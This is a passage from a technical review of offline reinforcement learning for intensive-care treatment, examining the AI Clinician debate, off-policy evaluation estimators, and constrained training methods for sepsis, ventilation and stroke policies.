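Part of the cause is that the training data stop after 20 four-hour steps. To give every patient an outcome, the developers added a final transition from the last recorded state to survival or death. A patient who is still on a vasopressor at that point and is alive 90 days later appears to have gone straight from that state to survival. The model isn't given the step a patient has reached, so it predicts these sudden endings throughout the stay, with some patients leaving within hours of admission.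 Ji and colleagues also blame the four-hour steps, since a dose given briefly at the start of a step counts as the dose for the whole step.

Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. But Ji and colleagues found that the lengths were distributed differently despite the similar averages. Real stays clustered around the middle lengths, while the simulated ones were most often very short.

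Another patient's case shows how a missing diagnosis can distort simulated outcomes. A man who had collapsed turned out to have advanced lung cancer, with pneumonia behind the tumour. Twelve days after his data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. All five simulations of his stay ended in survival, although the policy recommended only limited fluid and vasopressor. The model had no adequate record of the cancer. Its reward also counted only survival, though his doctors may already have had a different aim.

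Leaving treatment history out of the state can produce equally extreme recommendations. In the data used by Lu and colleagues, doctors gave no vasopressor 84 per cent of the time, but a policy learned without past treatment in the state recommended the drug at every decision. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do worse, and doctors are less likely to give them more. A model that lacks data on earlier doses will therefore underestimate the harm of continuing treatment.

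### The dispute over untreated low blood pressure

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) had earlier argued, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, that the AI Clinician gave too little treatment. They built their own version with one-hour steps, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment between hours 20 and 35, although the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg for much of that time.

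Jeter and colleagues blamed both the reward and the scoring method. A reward based only on 90-day survival gives no direct credit for restoring blood pressure. The scoring method gives almost no weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy, so deaths among the sickest patients may barely lower a policy's score if it recommends different treatment from what their doctors gave. They pointed out as a warning sign that a policy of never giving either drug had scored higher than doctors in most of the developers' 500 trial models.

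Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for never treating comes only from patients who received neither drug, and those are the healthiest. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and a small, unrepresentative group of patients, and had then picked a single case. That patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests that something outside the record explained their decision.

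The reply is right that one patient in a different model cannot show how the AI Clinician behaves. The reply's point about average doses is weaker, because a policy can recommend more vasopressor overall and still undertreat the sickest patients, as the program that Lu's team studied did.

### Testing the AI Clinician for hazardous decisions

A larger test gave more favourable results. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, who included some of the AI Clinician's developers, worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous decisions. They then counted how often doctors had made these decisions and how often the AI Clinician would have. Blood pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury.

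| Hazardous decision | Doctors | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with blood pressure below 55 | 53.7% of 29,089 cases | Less often |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 cases | Less often |
| No fluid, with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% of 661 cases | No significant difference |
| Highest fluid dose, with adequate blood pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 cases | Less often |

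Doctors made a total of 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each such decision, which reduced its total to 18,929.

This is evidence against the claim that the AI Clinician is more reckless than doctors, but the margin is modest. Doctors made about 6,500 overdosing errors of the two kinds, and the AI Clinician would have made fewer. At least 13,000 of its hazardous decisions must therefore have been failures to treat low blood pressure, more than four in ten of the cases where that error was possible. So Jeter's concern has some basis, although doctors withheld treatment even more often.

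The study may also overcount doctors' mistakes. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably still include some dying patients whose doctors chose not to treat low blood pressure, and that doctors may have had good but unrecorded reasons for other decisions. The significance test treats cases as independent, although many come from the same patients, so it overstates the certainty of the differences. The study did not examine what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions.

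None of the four tests would flag the recommendation for the woman recovering from bypass surgery, because they detect treatment that is clearly dangerous given the patient's measurements, not moderate doses with little evidence behind them. The recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours is 212 ml an hour, below the 240 ml an hour that counts as the highest dose, and the recommended vasopressor dose of 0.13 is far below the limit of 0.65.

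### Ventilator settings

Outside sepsis, the clearest evidence comes from mechanical ventilation. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ordinary deep Q-learning with DeepVent, which penalises unfamiliar treatments. The highest possible total reward was 1, so any estimate above 1 had to be wrong. Deep Q-learning's average estimate exceeded 1 even for in-distribution patients, and by more for out-of-distribution ones. DeepVent's stayed below 1 for both groups. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that deep Q-learning significantly overestimated values for out-of-distribution patients, and excluded it from further comparison.

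Impossible value estimates are stronger evidence of extrapolation error than an odd dose, which might have a good medical reason. But they do not show that the error changed the treatment. The 2022 study suggests only that overestimation may have caused the ordinary program's unsafe ventilator settings. An estimate below 1 can also be wrong, since a policy whose patients would average 0.6 could still receive an estimate of 0.9.

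## Can tests on past records reveal the problem?

The direct way to measure a policy is to treat patients with it and average the results. Researchers would not do that with an untested policy, so they first use off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under a different policy to estimate how the new one would perform. They usually set aside some patients' records for this, to avoid judging a policy on the cases it learned from.

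Testing on held-out patients protects against some lucky results, but those patients come from the same hospitals and doctors as the training patients. If the training records contain no untreated patients in deep shock, the held-out records will probably contain none either. The AI Clinician's dose with six survivors out of six would also be hard to check this way, because a test set a quarter the size of the training data would contain only one or two patients who received that dose in the same state.

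### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling uses the past patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. It gives them extra weight to stand in for similar patients whose doctors did something else. If doctors gave the policy's treatment to one in five patients in a state, each of those patients counts five times. For a whole stay, the weight of patient i is a product over all the decisions:

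wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_data(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the new policy and π_data is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is (1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Rᵢ, where N is the number of patients and Rᵢ is patient i's total reward. The estimate is right on average if the state includes every confounder and positivity holds.

Most clinical policies recommend a single treatment in each state. For such a policy, π is 1 for that treatment and 0 for the others, so a patient's weight falls to zero if the doctor chose a different treatment at any step. Suppose doctors agree with the policy at 60 per cent of steps, independently each time. The probability that they agree throughout a 13-step stay is 0.6¹³, or about 0.13 per cent, so about 5 patients in a test set of 3,855 would keep a nonzero weight. One death among those five would raise the estimated death rate by 20 percentage points.

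Short stays match far more often than long ones. A four-step stay has a 13 per cent chance of matching throughout, about a hundred times that of a 13-step stay. In theory the weights correct for this, since a matching 13-step stay counts about 766 times and a matching four-step stay about 8 times, but a small sample may contain no matching long stays.

Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in their Boston sepsis data. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80 per cent of them and testing it on the other 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with the usual 13. The team also tested a policy that always gives the doctors' most common treatment in each state. No policy that picks a single treatment per state can match the doctors' choices more closely, yet only 167 patients had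 a weight above zero, with an average stay of 6 steps.

The plain estimates were useless, with a spread many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

estimated value = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weighted estimate is an average of real outcomes, so it always looks plausible. But it still comes from the same few patients, and Gottesman and colleagues treat the very wide spread of the plain estimates as a warning about the weighted ones.

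One weighted method ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, including the doctors' own. As in the dispute over the AI Clinician, that policy's score came only from untreated patients, who were less ill than the rest. The weights are supposed to correct for this by giving extra weight to untreated patients who were severely ill. If the records contain no such patients, the method still divides by the weights of the patients it has, so you can't tell from the score that the severely ill are missing.

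### How many patients determine the estimate?

Gottesman and colleagues defined the effective sample size as the number of patients with a weight above zero. This is generous when the weights are uneven, so many studies use a formula from survey statistics:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If ten patients each have a weight of 1 and an eleventh has a weight of 100, the simple definition counts all eleven, but the formula gives 1.2. The second figure is a better description because the eleventh patient's outcome has 91 per cent of the weight in the average.

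The weights are estimates too. Nobody knows the probability that a doctor would choose each dose, so researchers train a model to predict it. If the model underestimates that probability by a tenth at each of 13 steps, the weight given to the patient's record will be almost four times too large. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that badly calibrated models of behaviour can make the results highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task.

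Some studies prevent extreme weights by assuming that doctors give every treatment at least occasionally. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes its model of doctors' choices with 5 per cent random choice. With 25 treatments, this would give each treatment a probability of at least 0.2 per cent and limit the ratio at each step to 500. The limit makes the estimate more stable but adds no evidence about treatments that doctors never gave.

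### Predicting the missing outcomes

Fitted Q-evaluation learns from every patient, including those whose doctors disagreed with the policy. It repeatedly fits a formula for Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ × Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

This resembles Q-learning, except that the target uses the treatments the policy would give in the next state instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Averaging the fitted values over patients' starting states gives the policy's value. The method is popular partly because it did well in large simulation studies (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026, *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*). *Insulin4RL* (2026), which introduces a dataset on insulin treatment in intensive care, uses the method because it works well with complex states and an unknown behaviour policy.

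Where no patient received the treatment the policy recommends, however, the formula has to extrapolate from other patients. Fitted Q-evaluation does not select the treatment with the highest estimate, so it avoids adding a new selection error at every step. But the policy may already recommend treatments that an earlier formula overrated, and a similar formula fitted to similar records may overrate them again.

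Researchers can also estimate transition probabilities from the records to build a learned simulator, then run the policy on simulated patients. If all six patients in the records who received a dose did well, simulated patients who receive it will tend to do well too, no matter how often the policy uses it.

Simulated estimates vary little between samples, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, while the model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. With their discount factor of 0.95, survival after 13 steps is worth about 51. For the learned policy to reach 70, every patient would have to survive and the average stay would have to fall by roughly half.

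Doubly robust methods combine a prediction with a correction from patients whose treatment matched. For one decision, the estimate for each patient is

Q(s, π) + [π(a | s) / π_data(a | s)] × [r − Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, π) is the predicted value of the policy's choice. The name refers to the fact that the estimate is right on average if either the value formula or the behaviour policy is correct.

For example, suppose the formula predicts 90 per cent survival under the recommended treatment. Each of 100 patients had a 5 per cent probability of receiving it, so each patient who did has a weight of 20. Five received it, as expected, and four of them survived. The correction averages −10 points over all 100 patients, giving an estimate of 80 per cent. If nobody had received the treatment, there would be no correction and the estimate would stay at 90 per cent. The combined method therefore relies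 entirely on the prediction where data are missing.

This probably explains one of the more hopeful results in the sepsis data. A weighted doubly robust method gave the learned policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, with a fairly narrow spread. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted method without a model, the spread widened and the advantage disappeared. They point out that the doubly robust method inherits the model's optimistic bias.

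Few studies can check estimates from past records by running the policy. Researchers could do this in the simulated ward with hidden glucose readings and in the insulin trial with binned data, and the estimates were too high in both.

### Mortality curves that fit any policy

Some researchers avoid these methods and plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the recommendation appears to be right. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy. They plotted the same curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and both had the same U shape. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

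The curve for no treatment shows only that sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other curves resemble it because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Each of the four dose levels above zero held a quarter of the doses given, and most of those doses were small compared with the few largest, so three of the four levels lie close to zero on the graph. Unless the policy recommends the top level, the difference between the dose received and the recommended dose is almost the same as the dose received.

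### Random choices that beat the doctors

A much larger comparison found that standard scores also failed to distinguish sensible policies from absurd ones. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten policies using sepsis data from MIMIC-III. Four came from reinforcement learning, one from a network trained to predict doctors' choices, and five from naive rules such as choosing at random. Each policy was scored on nine measures in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

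The table shows some of the results for the whole test set, using a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration. Scores nearer zero are better, and the doctors' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
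| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random choice did better than the doctors and three of the four learned policies. Under the doubly robust method, all ten policies beat the doctors by a wide margin, and giving everyone the highest doses came second. Giving no drugs and batch-constrained Q-learning both scored exactly −4.58, which may mean that the same few patients received nearly all the weight.

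Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the model of doctors' behaviour. Its errors tended to be largest where it predicted small probabilities, which produce large weights. The usual remedy is calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, but here it moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1 and made the largest weights even larger. Some naive rules still scored higher than the doctors after calibration.

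The results were less strange when the reward was based only on survival, and the learned policies generally beat the naive rules. But the leading algorithm changed with the reward, so a team that tried only one reward could easily have reported a clear winner. Deep Q-learning won most often with the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning won most often with survival. With an organ failure score, the network that predicted doctors' choices beat all four learned policies.

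These results all come from one dataset, and the evaluation method's poor performance doesn't show that the policies are bad. Luo and colleagues found a group of patients in which conservative Q-learning beat the imitating network on nearly every measure. They see this as a sign of real promise for some patients. But this was one of 12 subgroups, so the finding needs confirmation in new data.

### An apparent gain in stroke care

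A statistically convincing gain can also disappear when examined more closely. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 patients treated at 20 South Korean hospitals for strokes caused by blocked blood vessels. The policy chose among six options for preventing further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

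The effective sample size under importance sampling was about 94, or 0.2 per cent of the patients, although each patient had only two decisions, which should have made the method easier to use than in sepsis. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Each weight is a product of two ratios, so one this large means that the behaviour model gave at least one choice a doctor actually made a probability below one in 30 million. Rhee attributes the small effective sample size mainly to the policy's preference for an anticoagulant alone, which doctors had prescribed for 2.5 per cent of patients.

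The study therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. This was a clear improvement on the learning programs' own value estimates, which were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation across about 450 training runs. The first screen compared five families of algorithms using the same reward, and none showed evidence of improvement over doctors. Rhee then concentrated on conservative Q-learning and a cohort treated under newer guidelines. The study tried 14 reward designs in total but did not test every algorithm with every reward.

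With a standard reward, the policy scored 0.0069 above the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A sensitivity test suggested that only a very strong unrecorded confounder could explain this larger gain.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been at the start. Rhee therefore used a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 baseline facts that excluded treatment, and changed the reward to count only the difference between the actual and predicted result. After a similar adjustment to the deterioration penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). When the reward used disability at one year, for 35,744 patients, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The sensitivity test did not detect it because it concerns unrecorded facts, and the severity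 information was in the reward itself.

The adjustment is a sensible test because patients have the same baseline prognosis whichever policy treats them. Removing it from the reward should therefore shift every policy's value by the same amount and leave a real advantage intact. But the adjusted reward also dropped the standard reward's extra penalty for death and bonus for excellent recovery, and the learned policy changed with the reward. The study is thus stronger evidence that the gain was fragile than that confounding by severity explained all of it.

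The gain was also tiny from the start. On the disability scale, 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point, and Rhee treats one point as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Doctors in these hospitals followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. The task was also hardly sequential, because 98 per cent of the recorded features were the same at both decisions.

### Which checks are worth making?

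A study that uses importance sampling should report the distribution of the weights as well as the final estimate. The average weight should be close to 1, and a much lower average suggests that the records lack patients whom the policy would treat differently. Researchers should also compare the patients who account for most of the total weight with the rest. If those patients had unusually short stays or mild illness, the estimate would apply mainly to patients like them.

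The effective sample size summarises this in one number. Rhee uses a common rule of thumb that it should be at least 10 per cent of the number of test patients.

| Policy | Test patients | Effective sample size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sepsis policy, Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 25 | 0.6% |
| Doctors' most common treatments, Gottesman and colleagues | 3,855 | 167 | 4.3% |
| One-hour sepsis policy, Sun and Tang | About 2,750 | 48 | 1.7% |
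| Eight-hour sepsis policy, Sun and Tang | About 2,750 | 306 | 11% |
| Stroke policy, Rhee | 44,894 | 94 | 0.2% |

Only the eight-hour policy passes, but binning records into long time steps distorts the data. A percentage alone is also not enough, because 10 per cent of a small test set may be only a few dozen patients.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend testing policies that stay close to doctors' practice and allow several treatments in each state. More past patients then have a weight above zero, and doctors can choose among the options. But the test result applies only to the policy tested, so a hospital that later uses the top recommendation every time is following a different policy with less evidence behind it.

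Medical statisticians routinely check covariate balance, but reinforcement learning researchers seldom do. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should look alike after weighting. Spear and colleagues applied this check to the usual sepsis problem, with 25 treatments and up to 18 steps. They concluded that either the existing studies have a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy for such long courses of treatment.

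The noise arises because there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences after four steps, far more than there are patients, so most groups are empty or contain one person. The balance test uses the same kind of weights as importance sampling and fails for the same reason. The test may still be useful for the first few decisions.

Scoring trivial policies, such as random choice or no treatment, is an easy way to test the evaluation method. If one of them scores above the doctors, the method is probably at fault. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* tested random treatment in its simulations, and it scored well below both the doctors and the learned policies. That result makes a gross error in the method less likely but gives little evidence about whether smaller differences in scores are reliable.

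*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving sepsis patients intravenous treatment with never giving it, using a measure of organ failure on which lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with heavily overlapping intervals. An estimator that cannot separate those extremes is unlikely to rank two policies that differ by a few doses. A new estimator gave 62.1 and 68.6, with no overlap, but its results depend on assumptions about treatments missing from the record.

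Checking how closely a model's doses match doctors' doses is not a safe substitute for these tests. If Ren and Liao are right that their model copied comfort care, the copying made its doses match the recorded ones more closely, so the usual error score could not reveal the fault.

Researchers also need to check support state by state, because an average can hide the recommendations with the least evidence. They can count how often doctors gave the recommended treatment in each state, as Ji and colleagues did for the rebuilt AI Clinician, and report how often the policy would visit that state. They could also report how much of the policy's estimated gain comes from states with only a few examples. If most of it does, the overall estimate is little more than a guess, even if the interval around it is narrow.

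### When the estimators agree

Zhao recommends that studies report several estimators, with uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Disagreement between the estimators is informative. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, estimates from weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation varied substantially, and the intervals for three learning methods overlapped. The learned policies looked clinically plausible, but the evaluation gave no firm reason to prefer one of them.

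How closely two estimates need to agree depends on the size of the effect. In the stroke study, a weighted doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the apparent gain of 0.0069. After the reward adjustment, the gap shrank to 0.007, within Rhee's limit of 0.02. But that limit is nearly three times the original gain, so two estimates could meet it even if one showed a benefit and the other harm.

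Even close agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the methods are not independent. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* reports four estimates to "triangulate policy value", but its doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted Q-evaluation values and then corrects them. Where no patient received the policy's treatment, the correction is zero and the two methods must give the same result.

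All the methods also use the same recorded state. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with unrecorded glucose, doctors stopped treatment for 805, and 761 of those went home. For a policy of stopping treatment for everyone, importance sampling estimates 761 / 0.805 = 945 successes per 1,000 patients, or 94.5 per cent. The weighted version gives the same result, 761 / 805. Fitted Q-evaluation and a simulator would learn that proportion from the records, and the doubly robust method would make no correction to it. All five methods give 94.5 per cent, but the true figure is 87.5 per cent.

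*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) gives an exact condition for this kind of failure when there is one decision. Suppose a record merges patients with different histories. Without further assumptions about their outcomes, the data determine a policy's value only if, for each treatment, the ratio of the policy's probability of choosing it to the doctors' probability is the same for all the merged histories. In the glucose example, the condition fails because the ratio for stopping treatment is about 1.1 for patients with normal glucose and 20 for those with low glucose. Adding glucose readings to the records would fix the estimate, but adding more patients without them would not.

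## Can training keep a policy within its data?

Tests on past records can miss recommendations that the data don't support, so many researchers try to prevent them during training. Some methods limit which treatments a policy may choose in a given state. Newer ones also limit which states those treatments may lead to.

### Keeping to treatments that doctors gave

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning as a remedy for extrapolation error. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value estimate among all treatments in the next state. The batch-constrained version uses the highest among treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give there. For a short list of treatments, it permits treatment a in state s if

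π_data(a | s) / max π_data(a′ | s) ≥ τ

where the maximum is the probability of doctors' most common choice and the threshold τ is often 0.3. In the state where the rebuilt AI Clinician recommended a dose with six recorded cases, doctors had chosen their most common treatment 161 times. A treatment would need at least 49 cases to pass, so this rule would have excluded the dose.

Sun and Tang used a limit of this kind for sepsis. On four-hour test data, their policies had estimated survival less than one point above the clinicians'. A policy this close to usual care can do little harm, but the estimated benefit is also too small to distinguish from chance.

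The rule compares proportions, so it treats 3 cases out of 10 like 300 out of 1,000. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses counts instead. If a treatment has fewer than a set number of cases in a state, the new policy must give it exactly as often as doctors did. The policy gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-documented treatments. With a minimum of 20 cases, it would give the dose with six survivors about 1 per cent of the time (6 in 632), as doctors did. If the minimum is high enough, the new policy is very unlikely to be more than slightly worse than the doctors'.

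But this approach lets the policy change little where data are thin. The average cell in the AI Clinician's grid holds about 13 decisions, so a minimum of 20 would probably hold the policy to doctors' existing habits in most of the grid. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* applied the approach to sepsis records in which doctors' usual choice in almost every state was to give no vasopressor, so a policy tied to those habits will mostly withhold the drug too.

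### Lowering the value of rare treatments

Conservative Q-learning allows every treatment but lowers the estimated value of those that doctors seldom gave. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that the program minimises as

E_data[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + β × (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)])

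The squared term fits the estimates to the records, as in ordinary Q-learning. E_μ[Q(s, a)] is the average estimate when a rule μ picks the treatments. This rule might choose at random or follow the current policy, so it often picks treatments that doctors did not give. Minimising this term lowers the estimates for those treatments. The term with the minus sign raises the estimates for treatments in the records. β sets the strength of the penalty.

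For a table of estimates with fixed targets, the minimum has a simple form:

Q(s, a) = target − (β / 2) × [μ(a | s) / π_data(a | s) − 1]

If μ is the learned policy, the ratio in brackets is the right-hand factor of the coverage ratio. The example below uses β = 2 and a rule μ that picks each of three treatments equally often. Values run from −100 to 100, as in the AI Clinician.

| Treatment | Share of patients who received it | Change in estimated value |
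|---|---|---|
| Fluid only | 90% | +0.6 |
| Fluid and a low vasopressor dose | 9% | −2.7 |
| High vasopressor dose | 1% | −32.3 |

With β fixed, the penalty depends on a treatment's share of the records, not on the number of cases. At the same share, the high dose loses 32 points whether one patient or 10,000 received it. A penalty of 100/√n would shrink as the number of cases, n, grows.

The ventilator policy DeepVent uses conservative Q-learning, and its average value estimates stayed below the possible maximum. In a sepsis comparison by Yan and colleagues, a conservative policy chose doses close to the doctors' in 79 per cent of decisions.

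### Learning only from recorded treatments

Implicit Q-learning never estimates the value of an unrecorded treatment during training. It replaces the maximum over all treatments with a value V(s) fitted to the treatments that doctors gave in state s. The fit gives weight τ (unrelated to the threshold above) to squared errors where a recorded treatment is worth more than V(s), and weight 1 − τ where it is worth less. With τ at one half, V(s) is the average value of the recorded treatments, and a higher τ moves it towards the value of the best one.

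For example, if 90 per cent of patients received a treatment worth 60 and 10 per cent received one worth 80, the average is 62, but the fitted value is 70 with τ = 0.9 and about 78 with τ = 0.99. The program then learns a policy by imitating the doctors, with more weight on treatments worth more than V(s).

This prevents errors from treatments that nobody received, but treatments that very few patients received can still cause them. The dose with six survivors is in the records, so its lucky result would still affect training. Wanjari points out that implicit Q-learning has no way to detect unfamiliar data, and found that it chose the doctors' treatment in 69 per cent of decisions on sepsis records.

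### Familiar treatments and unfamiliar states

All these methods compare a treatment with what doctors did in the patient's current state. They do not check which state the treatment leads to, so a policy can pass this comparison at every step and still bring the patient to a state that very few patients in the records reached.

These training limits do little to restrain a policy once a patient reaches a state missing from the records. The conservative penalty applies only to recorded states. A batch-constrained policy still chooses from a list of permitted treatments, but that list comes from a model of doctors' choices, which is also extrapolating.

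*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan) describes correcting unfamiliar states as a popular approach, but argues that earlier versions make a policy less flexible and less robust.

### A guard on states as well as treatments

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yan et al., NeurIPS 2025) constrains whole courses of treatment. Its first part, a classifier called a guardian, finds the smallest region that contains at least a set share of the recorded combinations of state and treatment. It treats any combination outside that region as unsupported.

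The program also fits a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to simulate courses under the new policy. Each step outside the boundary has a cost g of 1, and each step inside has a cost of 0. The policy must keep the expected total below a limit c:

E[Σₜ γᵗ × g(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ c

If γ is close to 1, the sum is roughly the expected number of steps outside. The chance of leaving at all cannot exceed that number, so a limit of 0.05 allows at most about 5 per cent of simulated courses to leave. This limit would rule out the policy in the earlier example, which had a 5 per cent chance of leaving at each step.

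Separate safety constraints require the policy to limit the time that simulated patients spend with blood oxygen saturation below 92 per cent or urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. These constraints are needed because the records include unsafe care, so a dangerous treatment can appear often in the data.

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) aims to infer such limits from past treatment instead of having someone choose them, so that a policy avoids excessive doses and abrupt changes. But doctors may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous or because it is unfashionable, and their choices alone do not show which.

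Training can discourage a policy from leading patients into rare states, but some patients will already be in one when they arrive. The system needs a separate bedside warning for those patients.

### Does the guarantee hold?

Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that the policy will stay within the supported region with high probability. In the preprint, the number of samples N has to satisfy

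N > √( ln(1/δ) / [2 × (α_c − α)] )

where δ is the accepted chance that the classifier is wrong, α is the share of data that an ideal boundary would leave out, and α_c is the slightly larger share that the learned boundary may leave out. With δ = 0.05 and a gap of 0.01 between the two shares, 13 samples would be enough. A sample is a single treatment decision, so one patient's stay might supply all of them.

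This cannot be right for a system with 13 patient variables and two drug doses. Thirteen points in 15 dimensions lie on a flat slice with no volume, so the smallest region around them would leave out almost every other patient.

Part of the problem is an apparent slip in the algebra. The proof in the preprint's appendix arrives at a different bound, which requires

N > ln(1/δ) / [2 × (α_c − α)²]

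or about 15,000 samples for the same settings. The dataset is large enough to meet this condition, although the bound assumes independent samples, and decisions about the same patient are not independent.

Even the corrected number of samples does not depend on how many variables describe a patient, because of a doubtful step in the proof. The proof uses the samples only to show that the ideal boundary would probably pass the test on the data. The learned region can then be no larger than the ideal one, and the proof concludes that the learned region must lie inside the ideal one. But a smaller region can still lie partly outside a larger one. To rule that out, the number of samples would normally have to grow with the flexibility of the boundary. In 15 dimensions, even the simplest boundary of this type, an ellipsoid, has 136 adjustable numbers, and the next simplest has 9,316.

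The guarantee also assumes that the shape of the boundary and the share α suit the data well enough for the ideal region to lie within the supported one, which is much of what a hospital would want to find out. It further assumes that no part of the supported region has very few cases, an assumption the preprint calls strong.

The number of variables does matter in a second guarantee, which concerns the accuracy of the estimated values. Its error bound includes the term

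√( ln(1/δ) / (N × h²⁸) )

where h is the distance over which the model averages similar patients. The exponent comes from counting 13 variables before treatment, 13 after it and two doses. With h = 0.5, it would take about 80 billion recorded transitions to reduce this term to 0.1. Yan and colleagues had 18,923 stays of up to 20 steps, or fewer than 400,000 transitions.

The NeurIPS abstract repeats the claim of guarantees but gives no sample size. The boundary guarantee also does not directly cover the system the team tested, which replaced the polynomial classifier with a simpler estimate of how densely the records cluster.

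None of this means that the guard is useless. It means that the case for it has to come from the experiments.

### A 78 per cent lower mortality estimate

The team tested several versions on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. Doses of fluid and vasopressor were continuous, and the reward rose as organ failure scores fell. The table shows average results. A match means the two doses were close.

| Policy | Matched doctors' doses | Reward | Estimated mortality |
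|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 73.5 | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 93.3 | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with the guard | 90.9% | 110.3 | 5.53% |
| Patient model with physiological limits only | Less than 0.01% | 7.7 | Not available |
| Patient model with both limits | 54.9% | 111.0 | 1.38% |

A policy trained on simulated patients with only the physiological limits almost never matched a doctor's dose, and its vasopressor doses changed about 12 times as much from step to step as the doctors' did. It still reduced the number of unsafe oxygen and urine readings in the simulation, presumably because it had found doses for which the patient model's predictions were wrong. Adding the guard against unfamiliar combinations removed this behaviour, which is good evidence that such a limit is necessary when a policy learns from a patient model.

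The claims that the method reduces mortality by 78 per cent (from 6.32 to 1.38) and raises reward by 51 per cent come from the last row. Neither figure measures patient outcomes. To estimate mortality, the team simulated treatment courses by looking up similar past patients and counted how many reached a state marked as dead. The policy had learned from the same kind of model, so an error that made a treatment look good in training could also do so in the test. The count also includes only deaths within the simulated course, while about 22.5 per cent of patients in the AI Clinician's data died within 90 days.

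A real reduction of 78 per cent from changing the doses would be very surprising, because Park and colleagues found that knowing the doses patients received hardly improved predictions of how ill they would become.

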